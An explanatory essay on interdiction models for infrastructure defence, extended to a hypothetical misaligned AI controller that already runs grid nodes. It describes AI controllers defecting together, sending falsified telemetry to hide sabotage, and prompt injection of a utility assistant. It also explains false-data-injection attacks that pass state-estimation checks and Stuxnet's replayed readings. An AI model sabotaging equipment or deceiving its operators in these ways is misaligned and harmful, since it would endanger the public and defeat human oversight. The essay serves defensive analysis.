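# Interdiction models when the attackers are AI systems already running the infrastructure

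## Interdiction models, infrastructure control and AI operators

An interdiction model is an optimisation model in which an attacker disables parts of a network to do the most damage, given that the operator then responds as well as possible. The solution is the most damage an attacker of a given strength can do and the targets that produce it. Researchers also call these attacker-defender models. They date from the 1950s, and analysts have since applied them and related models to power grids, pipelines, subways and airports. The attacker is usually an outsider. The question here is what happens to these models when the attacker is an AI system that already runs part of the network.

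### How a control room runs a network

A power grid has to match generation to demand at every moment while keeping each line and transformer within its limits. *Power system control*, from the engineering society IEEE, describes three layers of control: automatic loops inside individual devices, dispatch software in a control centre, and human operators who supervise the automation and can override it.

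The basic unit of infrastructure control is the control loop, which the US standards institute NIST describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as voltage or flow, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set-point, the output level that a node has been set to hold. A node is any controllable part of the network, such as a generator, battery, pump or substation. If the reading differs from the set-point, the controller moves an actuator, such as a breaker, valve or motor, to correct the difference. Loops can be nested, with a measurement in one determining the set-point of another, and they repeat on cycles of milliseconds to minutes.

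The control room supervises many of these loops. It receives telemetry, the measurements that nodes send, from sites across a region. Software uses these to calculate how much each generator should produce, and the control room sends out set-points. Suppose that evening demand rises by 100 megawatts. The operator raises the set-point of a gas plant by 60 megawatts and orders a battery to discharge at 40. A few seconds later the telemetry shows both changes, and the operator moves on. The operator's main evidence that the battery is discharging is a reading that the battery itself sent.

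Some equipment acts without waiting for the control room. A protective relay measures the current in a power line and opens a breaker within a fraction of a second if the current is dangerously high. This protects equipment, but each relay responds only to conditions in its own part of the grid. When one line trips, its power shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and trip too.

Losing the ability to monitor and control a network can be enough to start such a cascade. NIST gives the example of a power grid whose microwave communications fail. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit may go offline, a transmission substation may lose power, and the resulting imbalance can spread into a blackout over a large area. NIST recommends that systems degrade in steps, from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and finally to manual operation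 with no automation. Water, oil and gas networks use the same kind of remote monitoring and control.

### Finding the worst attack

Engineers have long tested grids against accidents, commonly requiring that no single failure cripple the system. A grid can meet this standard and still be an easy target, because an attacker can choose which components to hit. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005) concluded in *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses* that one person with a high-powered rifle could gravely damage an entire grid by shooting at very reliable components in a few key substations. They regard estimates of how likely each component is to be attacked as guesses, and prefer to plan for what is possible.

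Their alternative is to let the attacker choose. The attacker moves first and knows the network perfectly. The operator then reroutes power and resets generators to cut off as few customers as possible. A computer searches for the attack that leaves the operator worst off after that response. The four authors admit that "defender" in "attacker-defender" is a misnomer, because the second player only runs the system. It helps to distinguish the operator, who runs the network from moment to moment, from the defender, the planner who decides beforehand what to protect.

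One of their examples covers a section of the US grid with roughly 500 substations and demand of up to 60 gigawatts. The attack budget, which limits what can be hit, is ten attackers. Destroying a line takes one attacker, a transformer two, and a substation three. The worst plan the software found destroys three substations and one line. Full repair takes 15 days, during which customers go without 356 gigawatt-hours. The shortfall at the peak is 2.8 gigawatts, enough for nearly three million homes.

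If the defender then uses guards and walls to make those three substations invulnerable, the next-worst attack deprives customers of less than 160 gigawatt-hours. Hardening four more reduces the figure to 90. Protecting seven of about 500 substations therefore removes three quarters of the damage, at least against this attacker and under repair times that Brown and colleagues call optimistic. They wrote for governments and businesses deciding where to spend on protection, and the US Departments of Homeland Security and Energy helped to pay for the grid software. Applying the same method to Saudi Arabia's crude-oil pipelines revealed three targets whose loss would cut output from around 9 million barrels a day to 3.7 million.

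Interdiction models search over whole sets of targets because damage depends on the combination struck, which a ranked list of important components would not capture. In another study by the same researchers, of an airline with a network of airports, the most damaging single airport to strike was City A, but the most damaging pair was Cities B and C.

These models assume that the attacker has a budget, that a component stops working when hit but does nothing worse, and that the operator then sees what has happened and makes the best use of everything that remains. Brown and colleagues also assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge, which they defend as prudent because a less informed attacker can only do less harm. They "find no difficulties" in assuming that the operator runs the system optimally. That is reasonable when the attackers are terrorists with explosives, because the surviving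 generators still respond to the operator's controls.

### Where AI sits in the control loop

How far AI systems have entered these loops varies widely. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other government agencies, describes where they are used. Close to the machinery, the typical AI is a small predictive model. Some modern controllers run one to spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state. Language models mostly work further up, in the business systems, on data exported from the control network. The guidance also covers AI agents, software that can make decisions and start actions on its own.

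Utilities' everyday uses of AI are mostly advisory. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that they use it to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, and that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why. Uses in New York include inspecting facilities, modelling outages and serving customers (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). State regulators there now want each utility to report on its AI use twice a year (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports their reason, which is that managing utilities with AI creates new risks for critical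 infrastructure.

AI systems have begun to control power grids directly, on a small scale. State Grid Zhejiang, a Chinese power company, is piloting a dispatch agent on the distribution grid of Xinchang County, according to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). The company trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good outcomes. Researchers have gone further on test networks. *Semantic Reasoning Meets Numerical Precision* (2025) presents a group of language-model agents that detect when a grid is outside its operating limits and bring it back within them by switching lines, using batteries and reducing demand, all "without human intervention".

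A grid in which AI controls most nodes is still an assumption, one that goes beyond current practice and against official advice. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and to keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually, which would leave them largely unable to use the manual fallback.

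### The embedded attacker

An embedded attacker is an adversary that already operates nodes with legitimate authority. For example, a utility might make an AI agent the controller of a fleet of grid batteries. The agent holds the passwords, receives the telemetry, and chooses the set-points that the batteries follow. If it begins to work against the utility, it needs no new access and leaves no trace of a break-in. A malicious control-room employee is also an embedded attacker, though one person reaches less of the network.

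In a more familiar threat, a hacker outside the grid may use AI to find software flaws or write convincing fraudulent emails. AI makes this attack cheaper and faster, but the hacker still has to break in, unlike an AI system that already runs the grid. An interdiction model can therefore represent the change as a larger budget for the attacker.

A hacker may instead capture an AI system that the utility uses. *SoK*, a survey of advanced AI in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes such a case. A grid company has an AI assistant that reads manuals, incident tickets and notes on the network's layout. An adversary tampers with one of those sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, which a tired operator accepts. CISA's guidance lists a similar attack, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants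 text that an AI system then treats as instructions.

A captured system and an embedded attacker may look identical on the wires, but behind the captured system is a person who picked the target, worked to find a way in, and depends on a route that the utility can find and close. Closing it returns control of the assistant to the utility. An embedded attacker needs no such route, so the utility can only replace or overrule the controller. The distinction is less clear when a hacker corrupts a vendor's update, because the hacker could capture every system that installs it and would then have reach similar to an embedded attacker's.

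Security research has mostly dealt with human attackers. Thapa and colleagues list opportunists, criminals, hacktivists, state-sponsored groups and actors with inside help as adversaries. They do not list AI systems acting on their own account, although they include "misaligned objectives" among the ways people can lose control. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from those its developers or operators intended.

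Interdiction models have always assumed an attack and measured the harm it would cause. Brown and colleagues, for example, assumed ten terrorists without first establishing that they existed. The analysis below likewise assumes that misaligned AI systems attack the networks they run, and examines the consequences. Whether they would ever do so is a separate question that interdiction models cannot answer, and the evidence on it is covered later.

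### Three changed assumptions

Putting an embedded attacker into an interdiction model changes three things.

**AI systems that already run the infrastructure have no attack budget in the usual sense.** Ten saboteurs can reach only so many substations, but a controller that already commands a hundred nodes needs no extra resources to misuse all of them. If the budget is simply deleted from the model, the worst attack is to hit everything within reach, and the result no longer helps a planner decide what to protect. The model needs another limit, and the obvious candidates are how much of the network each controller commands and how far it can go before somebody notices and stops it.

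**Monitoring and response run through compromised components.** In the standard model, an attacked node is disabled and does nothing. An embedded attacker can also produce a turned node, which keeps working, but against the operator. Suppose the battery in the earlier example is ordered to discharge at 40 megawatts. If it is disabled, the grid is 40 megawatts short. If it is turned, it can charge at 40 megawatts instead, leaving the grid 80 megawatts short, while reporting that it is discharging as ordered. The operator will notice the shortage, but the telemetry will suggest that the cause is elsewhere, and the next battery the operator calls on may have the same controller.

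The operator then needs an independent channel, meaning a sensor, breaker or communication line that does not pass through any suspect component. CISA and its partners suggest something close to this for ordinary AI errors, with staff trained to check AI outputs against separate voltage or temperature readings, or their own senses.

**Many insiders can act at once.** A human conspirator has to recruit others one at a time, and each approach risks exposure. AI controllers at different sites may be copies of a single model, so whatever leads one to defect could be present in all the others. The defecting set is the group of nodes whose controllers turn against the operator at the same time. Its size matters a great deal in a grid designed for single failures. In the example, an ordinary reserve would cover the 80 megawatts the operator loses when one battery's controller defects, but the operator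 loses 800 megawatts if ten defect in the same minute.

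## 1955 to 2011: outside attackers with a limited budget

### From Soviet railways to power grids

Interdiction models began during the Cold War, when US planners wanted to know how to stop the Soviet rail network from carrying military supplies into eastern Europe. RAND, a research institute working for the US Air Force, addressed the question in a secret report, Harris and Ross's *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities* (1955).

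Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense*, trace the max-flow/min-cut theorem to that study. The theorem concerns networks whose links have limited capacities. The most traffic that can get from the start to the destination equals the smallest combined capacity of any set of links whose removal would separate the two. A planner can therefore use the same calculation to find how much a railway can carry and where to cut it.

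In *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems* (2014), Alderson, Brown and Carlyle rebuilt the Soviet network as a modern interdiction model. The intact network carries 163,000 tons a day. Four well-chosen cuts reduce this to about 50,000 tons, and seven stop the traffic completely. They tried 10,000 random attacks for each number of cuts. As that number grew, even the most damaging random attack did much less damage than the worst possible attack of the same size.

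The original model only distinguished a network that lets traffic through from one that does not. Later researchers asked what an attacker who cannot cut everything should do. Wollmer (1963), in *Some Methods for Determining the Most Vital Link in a Railway Network*, let the attacker destroy one link. The best choice depends on how the enemy would respond. If the enemy has plenty of trains, the attacker should destroy the link whose loss most reduces the number that can run. If trains are scarce, the better target is the link whose loss forces them onto the longest routes.

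In Kevin Wood's *Deterministic Network Interdiction* (1993), the attacker spreads limited resources over several links to minimise what the operator can still move. Wood also showed how to turn the contest between attacker and operator into a single problem that a computer can solve, using a technique explained below.

Salmerón, Wood and Baldick applied the method to power grids in 2004. They put a standard industry model of power flow inside the interdiction model, because a model of railway traffic would give wrong answers. A dispatcher picks a train's route, but electricity divides among all the available lines according to physical laws. Grid operators may run a power-flow model thousands of times a day to check that the grid could survive any single failure. The 2004 work also followed repairs over time, so that a component that takes weeks to replace counts for more than one that takes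 a day. The grid software behind the ten-attacker example in the previous section grew out of this research.

### The attacker and the operator

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, wrote the model in a form that fits almost any network. An attack plan, x, is a list with a 1 for every component that the attacker hits and a 0 for every other. X is the set of plans within the attacker's means. The operator's decisions, such as how much each generator produces, are y, and Y(x) is the set of decisions still possible after attack x. Finally, c is a list of costs, including a penalty for unmet demand, so that cy is the total cost of running the system. The attacker's problem is

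> max over x in X, min over y in Y(x), of cy.

This is a bilevel model, meaning that one optimisation problem is nested inside another. In the inner problem, the operator finds the cheapest way to run what is left after a given attack. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the attack within its budget that makes this minimum cost as high as possible.

The attack budget is part of the definition of X. In its simplest form it is

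> sum of x ≤ T,

where T is the number of components the attacker can hit, for example because there are T squads of saboteurs. Analysts can also charge more for hard targets, as in the grid example where a line took one attacker and a substation three.

This kind of game, in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying, is called a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. Brown and colleagues list three conditions for using it here: the players move in sequence, the attacker can predict perfectly how the operator will respond, and the attacker uses that knowledge to do as much harm as possible.

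The result depends heavily on what the second player can see. Another model in the 2006 paper covers the US border near Yuma, Arizona, where the defender places patrols and sensors and an infiltrator then chooses a route. When the infiltrator can see all the defences, including two checkpoints and a helicopter, the chance of detection is 0.11. One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raise it to 0.6. Brown and colleagues trust the comparison more than the absolute figures, and expect that infiltrators would eventually learn about the hidden defences.

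In the four-source example, a town needs 100 megawatts of electricity. Generators A, B and C can supply 50, 40 and 30 megawatts, and battery D can supply 20. The operator uses them in that order, so on a normal day A and B run at full output, C supplies the last 10 megawatts and D is idle. Unmet demand is the only loss counted, and the battery holds enough charge that its storage limit can be ignored.

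The four sources can supply 140 megawatts between them, which leaves 40 in reserve. An attack therefore leaves the town short by whatever capacity it removes beyond 40 megawatts. An attacker who can remove one source should choose A. The operator then turns C up to 30 megawatts and D up to 20, but the town is still 10 megawatts short. Removing B, C or D alone causes no shortage.

### Turning two levels into one

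A maximisation that contains a minimisation is hard to compute, because each candidate attack requires solving the operator's whole problem again. A large grid has far too many combinations of targets to try them all.

Wood's technique relies on linear programming, the study of optimisation problems in which the objective and constraints are all linear. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual, a maximisation problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual's variables measure how much one more megawatt of demand would add to unmet demand, and how much one more megawatt of capacity at each source would reduce it. Replacing the operator's problem with its dual makes both levels maximisations, so they can be merged into one.

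In the four-source example, let s be the shortage, u the capacity of a source and y its output. For a given attack, the operator minimises s subject to

> y(A) + y(B) + y(C) + y(D) + s = 100, with each y between 0 and u(1 − x).

Let p be the price of demand and m the price of capacity at each source. The dual is to maximise

> 100p − the sum over sources of u(1 − x)m, where p ≤ 1 and each m is at least p and at least 0.

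There is a snag. Once the attacker is free to choose x, the problem contains x multiplied by m, so it is no longer linear. Brown and colleagues avoid this with a method that Cormican, Morton and Wood published in 1998. Instead of removing an attacked component's capacity, the model leaves it in place and charges so much for its use that the operator gains nothing by using it. A charge of 1 per megawatt is enough here, because that equals the penalty for a megawatt of shortage. The attack then appears in a constraint, where it no longer multiplies anything. The combined problem is to maximise

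> 100p − 50m(A) − 40m(B) − 30m(C) − 20m(D)

subject to p ≤ 1, each m at least p − x and at least 0, each x equal to 0 or 1, and the sum of x ≤ T.

If T is 2, the best choice is to set x to 1 for A and B. Their capacity prices fall to 0, while p and the prices at C and D equal 1. Unmet demand is then 100 − 30 − 20 = 50 megawatts, which is what the town loses when only C and D survive. Standard optimisation software can solve such problems with many thousands of variables.

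The step works only if the operator's problem is linear, or close enough to approximate as linear, and the attacker is maximising exactly the quantity that the operator is minimising. If the operator also has to make yes-or-no decisions, the dual is no longer an exact substitute for the operator's problem, and analysts use slower methods.

### When nobody knows the budget

T is usually the least certain number in the model. The defender knows the network, and often the operator's procedures, but can only guess how many squads an enemy might send. Analysts usually handle this by solving the model for a range of budgets (T = 1, T = 2 and so on) to see how the damage grows.

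In the four-source example the sweep gives these results.

| T | Worst attack | Capacity left (MW) | Unmet demand (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | A, B | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | 0 | 100 |

A standard reliability test would cover only the first row, where the town looks nearly safe. Losing a second source adds four times as much harm as losing the first, because the first loss has already used up the reserve.

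Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2015), in *Operational Models of Infrastructure Resilience*, found a similar jump in an invented fuel network with two depots and 14 customers. Its designers required that no single broken pipe cut off any customer. The operating cost, which includes a penalty for each undelivered barrel, is 25 dollars when the network is intact. The worst single break raises it to 33 dollars, and every customer still receives fuel. The worst pair of breaks cuts off five customers and raises it to 62 dollars. The worst sets of three, four and five breaks raise it to 87, 113 and 131 dollars. Alderson, Brown and Carlyle call a plot of the worst-case cost against the number of breaks a resilience curve.

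Operators do not always see the need for interdiction models. When Alderson, Brown and Carlyle asked an electric grid operator about losing several components at once, he replied, "Oh, that just can't happen." In his experience, single failures were rare and his staff repaired them quickly. That is a fair inference about accidents, but an attacker can cause several failures at the same time.

The analyst still has to choose where the sweep ends, because a sweep carried far enough reaches the loss of everything, which tells a planner very little. Brown and colleagues set the upper limit by asking what a group of people could plausibly do, and doubted that terrorists could strike more than ten substations in one region at the same time. That limit is a judgement about the attackers' ability to recruit, travel and keep their plans secret.

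Some defences make the choice of T less important. The 2006 paper also studies the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, an emergency stock of crude oil. With no defences, destroying its two storage sites reduces output to zero. If the defender protects a backbone of pipes and pumps, an attacker must destroy at least seven other components to halve the output. If the defender secures everything within ten miles of each storage site, three quarters of the capacity survives any number of attacks elsewhere.

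### Why the worst attacks do not nest

In the four-source example, each larger attack contains the smaller one: A, then A and B, then A, B and C. All four sources feed the town directly, so the damage depends on the total capacity removed, and the attacker takes the largest sources first. A ranked list of targets therefore works here, although it failed for the airline in the previous section.

*Network Interdiction* (Billingham and Martinez, 2022) describes a small network where such a list fails. The network can carry 20 units of goods from point A to point F. The best single cut is the link from A to D, which reduces the flow to 5 units. With two cuts, the attacker can stop the flow altogether, for example by removing the links from D to F and from E to F. The link from A to D is in neither of the two best pairs.

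This is because the links from D to F and from E to F are substitutes, and every route into F ends with one of them. Cutting both isolates F, but cutting only one leaves the other working, so neither is the best target for an attacker with one cut. The best single cut is further upstream, where some goods can still get around it. In general, the value of hitting a component depends on whether the rest of the attack also disables its substitutes. An attack of size n + 1 can hit a whole set of substitutes that was too large for an attack of size n, and may then not need to hit the earlier targets.

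Larger networks behave the same way. In the fuel network, one pipe is the worst single loss, is not in the worst pair, and is in the worst set of three. In an unnamed real power system that Alderson and colleagues describe, the target list changes repeatedly as the budget rises from one attacker to twelve, although one substation appears in every worst attack from a budget of six upwards. How often a component appears is a rough guide to its importance, but a planner who defended only the most frequent targets could still leave a damaging combination open to attack.

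### Adding a defender

The two-level model finds weaknesses without saying what to do about them. Brown and colleagues added a first move in 2006, in which a defender with a limited budget decides what to protect. Alderson and colleagues gave the resulting defender-attacker-defender model a more general form in 2011:

> min over w in W, max over x in X(w), min over y in Y(w, x), of f(y).

The defender chooses a plan w from the affordable plans W. The attacker sees it and chooses x from the attacks that remain possible, X(w). The operator sees both and chooses y to minimise the cost f(y). The 2006 version has a linear cost and deals mainly with hardening, which makes a component impossible to attack. In the 2011 version, the cost can rise more than proportionally, as delays do on a crowded road, and the defender can also build new components, which changes what the operator can do.

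If the defender in the four-source example can harden one source, A is the best choice. The worst shortage from losing one source then falls from 10 megawatts to 0, since the reserve covers any of the others. The worst two-source attack becomes B and C, which leaves the town 30 megawatts short instead of 50. If the defender hardened B instead, the attacker would remove A and C, leaving the town 40 megawatts short. With A hardened, the shortage can never exceed 50 megawatts, however large the attacker's budget.

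The best defence is often not obvious. Brown and colleagues tested the three-stage model on a standard test grid with 69 power lines, where the attacker could cut four and the defender could protect eight. Without defences, the worst attack costs 915,000 dollars an hour in unmet demand. One sensible-looking plan protects the four lines in that attack and spends the rest of the budget as well as possible, but the attacker then cuts a different set of lines and the cost is 538,000 dollars an hour. The optimal plan protects only two of the original four and reduces the cost to 421,000 dollars an hour. Both plans protect the same number of lines, but the cost under the first is almost 28 per cent higher.

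Brown and colleagues could not yet solve full-size grids with all three stages. One difficulty is that the duality step removes only the innermost level. In 2011 Alderson and colleagues published a general algorithm that builds up a list of attacks, starting with the worst attack on an undefended network. The algorithm repeatedly finds the defence that performs best against the attacks on the list, then adds the worst attack on that defence. Because the list is incomplete, planning against it alone may underestimate the damage. The damage from the worst attack on any particular defence is an upper limit, since the best defence does at least as well. The algorithm stops when the two damage figures are within 1 per cent of each other.

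They demonstrated it on the seven bridges of Königsberg, known from Leonhard Euler's mathematical puzzle. In their version, 7,600 people cross the city each morning, and the average journey takes 37.6 minutes. Destroying the two bridges whose loss causes the most delay raises this to 82.1 minutes. If the city can harden one bridge, it should choose c, which lowers the average after the worst two-bridge attack to 75.9 minutes. If it can harden two, it should choose b and d, which lowers the average to 65.3. The best pair doesn't include c, so defences need not nest either, and a city that hardened c first and later got money for a second bridge could no longer have the best pair. Building one new, invulnerable bridge and hardening one old one gives an average of 53.5 minutes, compared with 55 for hardening four old ones.

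In 2019 the research organisation MITRE, which employed Billingham and Martinez, applied the method to real infrastructure instead of toy cities. It modelled the roads, railways and ports that the US military would use to send equipment overseas as a network of about 3,800 nodes and 5,200 links. MITRE found that an attacker with a very small budget could cause enough delay to endanger a mission, and that even fewer defences would prevent much of that delay.

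### The case for planning against the worst

One objection to planning for the worst attack is that it may never come, and money spent preventing it can't be spent on storms and worn-out equipment. The main alternative when these researchers were writing was to score each possible attack by multiplying the probability that someone attempts it, the probability that it succeeds, and the damage if it does. The US Department of Homeland Security used methods of this kind.

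Alderson and colleagues argued in 2011 that a fixed probability cannot describe an intelligent opponent. Attackers look at the defences and choose accordingly, so hardening one substation changes the chance of an attack on another. Two US National Research Council reports had already harshly criticised the department's approach. Alderson and colleagues also assumed that the attacker's only aim was maximum harm, because a more specific aim would have to come from experts' beliefs about what the attacker wants, and they considered those beliefs impossible to validate. The same objection could largely be made to guesses about what a misaligned AI system wants.

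Brown and colleagues defended the assumption that attackers have perfect knowledge as "strong but prudent", because the defender "can suffer no worse" if the attacker knows less. They also thought it fairly realistic. According to a captured al-Qaeda manual, public sources hold at least 80 per cent of the information needed about an enemy. When Brown and colleagues had teams of military officers plan attacks on real infrastructure from public sources, the teams often found all the information they needed.

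By 2015 the justification had broadened. Alderson and colleagues described the attacker as a device for finding the most damaging combination of failures, whether caused by terrorists, bad weather or bad luck. They called the approach "admittedly (and deliberately) conservative". Components that matter most in the worst case often differ from those that matter most on average. They regarded how to weigh the two as an open problem, and did not claim that their approach settles every spending decision.

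These are good reasons to prefer a worst-case model when the enemy is clever and unfamiliar. But the "no worse" claim only covers attackers weaker than the one in the model. If an attacker can do something the model leaves out, such as making a generator work against the grid, the real damage can exceed the calculated worst case.

### What the models took for granted

Later researchers removed four of the assumptions behind these models, roughly in the order below.

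| Assumption | In the four-source example | Relaxed from |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can see what the attacker has hit. | When A fails, the operator knows and turns up C and D. | 2009 |
| The attacker is an outsider, and a budget limits the attack. | Someone has to reach A and B to remove them. | 2013 |
| A component that the attacker hits stops working and does nothing worse. | Losing D removes at most 20 megawatts. | 2015 |
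| The operator wants what the defender wants. | The operator runs every surviving source that the town needs. | 2019 |

The researchers knew about some of these gaps. In 2011 Alderson and colleagues left cyber-attacks to future work. In 2015 they acknowledged that their models treat every component as either working or absent and "are not designed to assess the impact of hijacking", in which a component keeps running but no longer follows the rules. They also modelled a single strike at a single moment, because they expected both sides to behave differently after the first attack.

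The last assumption in the table received the least attention. It appears in the 2011 paper as a bracketed remark that the defender and the operator may be different entities but "share the same goals". This needed little explanation, since a city that hardens its bridges and the engineers who redirect its traffic both want to avoid gridlock, even if they disagree about other things.

The three-stage model nevertheless depends on that remark. Its formula contains only one cost, f, which the defender minimises in the first stage and the operator minimises in the third. The defender can use f to compare two plans only if the operator will minimise f under whichever plan the defender picks. An operator minimising some other cost might choose any y in Y(w, x), including one that makes f very large.

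Even in ordinary use, the models match reality imperfectly. Private companies own or operate most US infrastructure, and they care about profit as well as supply. The Königsberg model has no operator, only travellers who choose the routes that minimise total travel time for everyone, whereas real drivers mostly minimise their own. Such differences make the results less accurate but do not reverse them, because a profit-seeking utility still loses money during a power cut.

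An operator with the opposite goal does reverse them. The final "min" in the formula becomes a "max", and the model no longer needs an outside attacker. In the four-source example, such an operator could leave all four sources switched off, and the town would lose 100 megawatts with an attack budget of zero. Hardening A would not help, because it stops outsiders from destroying the generator but doesn't make the operator turn it on.

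## From 2009: attackers who falsify what the operator sees

In *Network interdiction and inspection models for cyber-physical security*, Amin (2017) says one weakness of interdiction models is that they assume the defender has "perfect observability of the attack". The assumption does little harm when saboteurs blow up a transformer, because the meters around it show the loss. But an attacker who can falsify the meter readings can make the operator's reserves useless without tampering with the reserves themselves.

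### How a control room checks its readings

A control room works out the condition of a grid from meter readings, some of which are always slightly wrong. Engineers call this step state estimation. The unknown quantities, such as the voltage angle at each substation, form the state x, a list of n numbers. The readings form a longer list z, of m numbers. In the simplified linear model that engineers often use for large grids,

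> z = Hx + e,

where e is the meter error and H is a table with m rows and n columns. The layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines determine H.

Because there are more readings than unknowns, the software can check the readings against each other. It finds the state x̂ that fits them best, calculates what the meters would show if x̂ were correct, and measures the mismatch, ‖z − Hx̂‖. If the mismatch exceeds a threshold, the software reports that at least one reading is bad.

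Suppose two generators, A and B, supply a town, with one meter on each generator and a third on the total arriving in the town. A has failed and B is delivering 40 megawatts, so accurate meters would read 0, 40 and 40. If A's meter falsely reads 50, no pair of outputs fits all three readings. The best fit, weighting the meters equally, puts A at 33.3 megawatts and B at 23.3, and each reading differs from that fit by 16.7 megawatts. The operator can tell that something is wrong, but not which meter is wrong.

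### False readings that pass the check

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, found a way to falsify readings without increasing the mismatch. The attacker picks any error c to introduce into the estimated state, and adds a = Hc to the readings. The best-fitting state then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the mismatch becomes

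> (z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂.

This is the mismatch that existed before the attack, so if the original readings passed the check, the false ones pass too, however large c is.

In the three-meter example, an attacker who wants A to appear to be running chooses c = (50, 0). Multiplying by H gives a = (50, 0, 50), so the attacker adds 50 to A's meter and 50 to the town's. The readings become 50, 40 and 90, which agree perfectly even though A isn't running.

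Engineers already had methods for catching several related errors at once, but Liu and colleagues pointed out that all of them relied on bad readings producing a large mismatch.

The number of meters an attacker needs depends on whether the attacker can choose them. Any m − n + 1 meters are enough. The errors that pass the check form a family with n degrees of freedom, and each meter the attacker does not control removes at most one. An attacker with m − n + 1 meters leaves only n − 1 uncontrolled, so at least one attack is still possible. In the three-meter example, any two meters are enough.

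An attacker who can choose which meters to compromise needs far fewer. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on standard test grids, the largest with 300 buses (connection points such as substations) and 1,122 meters. Four meters were enough at the weakest point of these grids. On the largest grid, an attacker usually needed ten to introduce a specific error into one chosen quantity.

Their results for meters picked at random may be a better guide to an embedded attacker, which has whatever meters belong to its nodes. An attacker with 30 per cent of the meters could find an undetectable attack about 60 per cent of the time on the 300-bus grid, but only about 10 per cent of the time on a 118-bus grid. With 40 per cent, it was almost certain to succeed on the larger grid. These figures are only rough indications, because an embedded attacker's meters would be clustered around its nodes rather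 than spread at random.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged that their attack is hard for an outsider to carry out, because it requires learning H, which power companies usually keep secret, and tampering with the meters or their signals. An AI system that runs the state-estimation software already has H, and AI controllers already report the readings from their own nodes. Liu and colleagues used the linear model in their simulations and left more exact models of power flow to later research.

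### Stuxnet's recorded readings

Before that paper appeared, attackers had already built malicious software, Stuxnet, that could deceive the control room of the Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) used its code and what was known about the plant to reconstruct how it worked.

An early version of Stuxnet, uploaded to an anti-virus site in 2007, infected the controllers that protected centrifuges from excess gas pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and then replayed them in a loop during the attack. The control-room screens and software alarms received the recording while Stuxnet closed valves and the real pressure rose. The plant's control program kept running on the false readings, but its commands no longer had any effect.

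Separate pressure controllers could still have opened the relief valves. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet altered the calibration of their sensors so that any pressure would look normal.

A recording can pass a consistency check for much the same reason that a = Hc does. The recorded readings were all true at the same time, so they agree with each other. The attacker doesn't need to know H if the process is normally steady enough for old readings to look current.

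According to Langner, the replay was not part of Stuxnet's better-known later attack, which changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors, although many accounts place it there. The later version suspended the legitimate program, so any screen showing rotor speed would have kept displaying the last normal value. The rotors slowed from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 120 and then sped up again. Staff could have heard this if they had taken off their protective headsets, because the sound did not pass through any infected controller.

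Stuxnet is good evidence that capable attackers will falsify telemetry, but weaker evidence of how much damage falsifying it does. Langner notes that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had other causes.

### Dispatching on false data

Researchers have also built interdiction models in which the attacker falsifies data. In one example that Amin presents, the attacker falsifies dynamic line ratings. A line's rating is the most power it may carry, and a dynamic rating changes with conditions, because a line can carry more when wind and cold air cool it. The operator's software finds the cheapest way to meet demand within the false limits, and the attacker chooses the ratings that will make the operator overload the lines most.

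This is still a bilevel model, but the operator minimises cost while the attacker maximises overload, so the duality technique described earlier does not apply. Amin instead uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the equations and inequalities that an optimal solution must satisfy. Adding them to the attacker's problem as constraints makes the model predict the operator's response correctly. Some of them are either-or conditions. For example, either a line is at its limit or raising that limit would save nothing. Representing each either-or condition with a yes-or-no variable produces a problem that standard software can solve.

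In a three-bus test over 24 hours, the best attack mostly set ratings to one extreme or the other. The operator's software works correctly throughout, which helps the attacker predict its response. Amin's suggested defences include checking the controller's outputs and running several independently written versions of its software.

The same idea extends to any interdiction model. Let r be the condition of the network that the telemetry reports, and let y*(r) be the operator's best decision if r were true. The attacker's problem becomes

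> max over x in X, r in R, of C(y*(r), x),

where x is the real attack, R is the set of false reports the attacker can produce, and C is the resulting loss. In the standard model, the report always matches the attack.

In the four-source example, the town loses only 10 megawatts when A fails openly, because the operator calls on C and D. If A instead delivers nothing while reporting 50, the operator sees normal readings and leaves B at 40, C at 10 and D idle.

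| Megawatts | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to the operator | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Actually delivered | 0 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Delivered once the operator knows the shortfall | 0 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 90 |

The town loses 50 megawatts instead of 10. The extra 40 is the entire reserve, which works but goes unused because the operator sees no need for it.

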